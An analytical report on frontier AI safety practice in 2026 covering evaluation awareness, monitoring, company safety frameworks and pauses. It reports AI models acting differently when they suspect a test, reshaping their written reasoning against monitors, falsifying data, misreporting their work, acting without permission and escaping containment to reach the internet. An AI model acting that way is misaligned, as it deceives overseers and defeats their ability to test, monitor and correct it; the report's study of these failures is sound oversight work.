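Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessors. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore compared the models again, excluding runs in which either had mentioned this possibility. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

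That check works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes. In one set of tests, Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" that such reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models.

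In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in only 17 of 10,000. Across all of Apollo's tests, however, about half of Astra's runs at its highest reasoning effort included a remark that it might be under evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests whether or not it was faking good behaviour.

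Researchers could tell the two kinds of good conduct apart more directly by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test. If the model misbehaves only when the signs are absent, its earlier scores were misleading. The version without signs has to be convincing, though. OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and replayed runs and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the replays were realistic but not perfect.

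A developer can also check its forecasts from replayed conversations against what its monitors find after release. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, so it could do this for many faults. If the tasks were similar and the monitoring equally good, but misconduct was much more common after release than in tests, the model probably behaves better in tests. This check would still miss faults that the monitors can't detect, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research.

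Some tests should also play no part in training or release decisions. OpenAI built two of the tests in the earlier table after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned to pass them. If the company later uses them to decide which models to release, good scores will become weaker evidence, because managers will have dropped the versions that scored badly.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic's evidence

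Anthropic faces the same problem. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

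METR published a review of that estimate in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

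METR (2026) had made a similar criticism earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate AI research and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR's agreement about the level of risk is therefore reassuring only for now. A misaligned model can do less harm if its abilities are limited, whatever its test scores. But each new generation is more capable, so Anthropic will need better evidence that its models behave well when they don't think they're being tested.

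## Company rules and insider testimony: release decisions under rivalry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lets the company do less on safety if its rivals do less. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes held back more than their published rules required.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical" capability.

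Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of danger if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the document, says more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence.

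The conditions prevent OpenAI from reducing its safeguards secretly or without limit, but the condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model carries 10 units of risk, while OpenAI's carries 1 with full safeguards and 2 with reduced ones. Reducing the safeguards doubles OpenAI's own risk but raises the total by only about 9%, from 11 to 12. If the rival's model carried 50 units, the total would rise by about 2%.

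Another passage has no such conditions and applies to every release of a model above a threshold. When OpenAI's internal advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", the danger that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

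The clause has some merit, because a company gains less by cutting corners if it knows OpenAI will respond. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly held back because their rivals could react. But the clause deters a careless company only if that company expects the response and cares about it.

The framework also covers only severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, and the framework exempts small updates unless they make a model unexpectedly more capable. An update like HH, which made ChatGPT more flattering but not more dangerous in the framework's sense, would not have triggered these rules.

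In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It announced in August that it was rewriting the document, but the April 2025 version, which includes the clause on rivals, still appears to be the latest published. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment but relaxed some details. For example,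 early signs that a model could copy itself and operate independently would lead to more testing instead of automatically leading to stricter safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

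How much this matters depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, and it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even attackers backed by powerful states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess alignment systematically and publish the results. These steps are useful, but none is a standard a model must meet before Anthropic trains or releases it.

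An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
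| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix doesn't cover the situation most like a race, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, so Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that situation. The situations that call for a delay may be rare. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual. Strong evidence about every competitor may also be rare. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing it, all five would do so only 33% of the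 time.

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It describes its earlier policy as a promise to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive defended the change to *Time* by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

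This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company could leave the most powerful models with less careful developers. But any competitor could make the same argument, and if they all did, none would pause first. The change may also make cooperation harder, because a rival deciding whether to be careful now has less reason to count on Anthropic. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

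Anthropic replaced the promise partly with disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and seeks outside reviews, such as METR's critical one. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, and the latest of those versions still lists the appendix on competitors.

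Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar qualification. In the February 2025 version, Google recommended its safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires a public announcement.

### Less time for testing

Rivalry can also weaken safety testing if managers allow less time for it, even if no rule changes. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine a model, when they had previously had months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly after reports of this kind.

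OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that keep up. It says experts still do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. But the framework requires only the automated tests for every covered model. The advisory group decides whether a deep dive is necessary, and outside testing depends partly on whether it is "available and feasible".

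Testing can be faster without being worse, because a computer can run a set of questions in an afternoon that would take people months. More frequent testing isn't always better, though. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over other work.

Time matters more for faults that no automated test yet measures. Suppose five experts explore a new model, and each has a 2% chance per week of noticing such a fault. Together they have about a 10% chance of finding it in one week and a 93% chance in six months. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research was a fault of this kind, and Apollo's three days of testing would have been unlikely to reveal it.

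Frequent releases make this worse, because a company that tested each version for six months would have several newer versions waiting. When OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor had been out for less than a month.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's strictest rule became relevant in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two-week training pause mentioned earlier.

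Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that if work fell short of these requirements, staff would have to stop it for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Even so, Astra reached the public in early September.

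Amodei (2026) then called on the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic would do at once, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He didn't propose stopping training, and he warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

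Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, and Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

The next pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In a separate case shortly afterwards, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to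 outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Altman called dropping the model a normal decision and said it wouldn't have been good for users.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards, which is the verification problem described in the race models. To help establish a common measure of progress, OpenAI had published data on how well its models predict text, even though rivals could learn from the data.

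On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others.

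Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, because a delay can shrink a company's lead considerably without changing when the world first gets a dangerous model. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, but if a rival is only three days behind, it will reach the same point three days later whatever Anthropic does. The delay would also postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly if progress depends more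 on other work, which Anthropic is continuing, than on when pre-training starts.

Even a complete six-week stop would have slowed Anthropic by less than it had recently sped up. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, 46 weeks of work would still produce about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

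### Changes in behaviour and changes in timing

Delaying a release gives a developer time to change a model but doesn't change it by itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

| Decision in 2026 | Effect on timing | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
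| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Probably some, because stronger alignment training followed |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models in September | 11 days | Little direct effect; OpenAI mainly strengthened containment |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Users wait for a later version | Keeps a less honest model from users |
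| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks | None yet |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Until its filters improve | May block more harmful requests, without changing the model's own tendencies |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | 14 days per model | None directly |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of selection in the sense used here. Managers compared a version with its predecessor, found that it behaved worse and withheld it from release. The decision also fits the theory that developers remove faults that hurt buyers, since a business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

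The delay of Anthropic's next model can't yet count as a change in behaviour, because the model doesn't exist. It could turn out better aligned than it would have been in November, but to establish that, Anthropic would have to show what its researchers changed during the delay and how much difference the changes made.

Neither OpenAI's decision in September nor Anthropic's in November depended on rivals doing the same. In February, Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to pause, but it later delayed training anyway. A weak rule therefore doesn't always lead to careless conduct, although a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again without breaking a promise.

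### What insiders could observe

Employees see more of these decisions than outsiders do, but what they see depends on their job. OpenAI's framework lets any employee request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with most staff. An engineer at either company may therefore know the evidence behind a release without having heard managers discuss the decision.

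The broadest statement came in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to help develop ways of pacing progress across the industry, in case that became necessary. Because so many of these companies' own employees signed, the pressure is hard to dismiss as an outsiders' theory. But the signatories described a general incentive and named no release that it had affected. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it was not very defiant.

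People who resign have less reason to protect their employer. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards and the 2023 study of sycophancy described earlier, left in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma was in a good position to see how Anthropic treated safety research, but he did not identify a model that the company had released too early, and he described similar pressure in himself and in society. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy two weeks after he left, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two events were connected.

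Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic later in the year, and his post on X, with bringing concerns about AI safety into the mainstream. That is evidence of public influence, but we can learn little from that alone about how Anthropic decides what to release. Zoë Hitzig, whose criticism of advertising appeared in an earlier section, raised a more specific concern, but she was making a prediction about OpenAI's incentives, not reporting that managers had ignored a safety test.

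Amodei (2026) generally answers such criticism by arguing that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he admits to many mistakes but maintains that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. As chief executive, he could see more of these decisions than almost anyone, but few people have more to gain from a favourable account of them.

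The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could settle most of the disagreement if they had a list of who now does the assessments and whom they report to.

Neither current nor former staff are a representative sample. People with serious objections are more likely to leave, and those who stay may own shares. Anthropic's policy forbids the company to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This removes one obstacle to speaking out, but staff may still worry about a reference or the share price. Embedded evaluators could be better witnesses if they were free to publish their findings, since they would see internal evidence without depending on the company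 for their careers.

### Recruitment, investors and auditors

If caution slows a company down, the company needs some other reason to be careful. Amodei believes reputation can be one, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect, less often, with customers and the press.

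thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but points out a weakness. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, whatever drew them there, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much such practices matter. The evidence also comes from the company that benefits. A better test would record which practices rivals adopted after losing candidates, and whether they would have adopted them anyway.

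Even if the effect is as strong as Amodei thinks, it should spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a company loses five researchers a year because it doesn't publish a safety report that would cost $10 million. If each researcher is worth $3 million to the company, publishing the report would leave it $5 million better off. If the same researchers wanted it to delay a model at a cost of $500 million, it would accept losing them. Recruitment might also concentrate cautious people in one company, leaving fewer at its rivals to object to a hasty release.

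Investors also watch release decisions. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, gives two reasons to doubt that the rise shows investors rewarding caution. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, so attentive investors already knew about it. At most, the rise shows that the announcement did not alarm investors.

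Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the warning supports the claim that Anthropic moved the training date. It also shows that the company regards caution as a commercial risk, even if caution also improves its reputation.

The government has also applied some pressure. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that they have until the end of the month to do so. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has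 settled what the auditors should check.

The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hope for more work from them. Anthropic's policy for its own outside reviewers warns against teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The accord has no legal force, so it can't guarantee such independence. It does give a careful company some protection if all six keep to it, because a requirement that slows every competitor equally doesn't make any of them fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi.

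### The charge of self-interested warnings

Companies that warn about AI also sell it, and critics suspect that the warnings serve their business interests. Calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. Strict rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. An agreement to slow down favors whichever company is ahead. If one company is three months ahead of another and both halve their speed, the second needs six months to reach the leader's current position.

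Tech Trenches makes a detailed case against Anthropic. No outsider saw the original date for pre-training, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares began trading, so the delay affected a training run that customers couldn't see. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which its 14-day rule exempts, and what counts as capabilities research, which the rule forbids. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a "marketing ploy" before the share offering, but chooses to take Amodei at his word. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

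Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of using regulation for its own benefit. In its defence, he was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and the employees who signed the July letter came from rival firms that would not all gain from the same rules. The incidents that prompted the warnings were real, and some of them embarrassed the companies involved. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it stands to profit, just as oil companies would profit from a real shortage of oil.

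A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its written statements. Calling for a law requires little sacrifice, especially if the law would bind everyone. Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos for four months. By thezvi's assessment, Anthropic had a clear advantage among the most capable models when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold a model that misled its users. The sceptics would have most trouble explaining a company that was behind, had a model its customers wanted and held it back only to protect other people.
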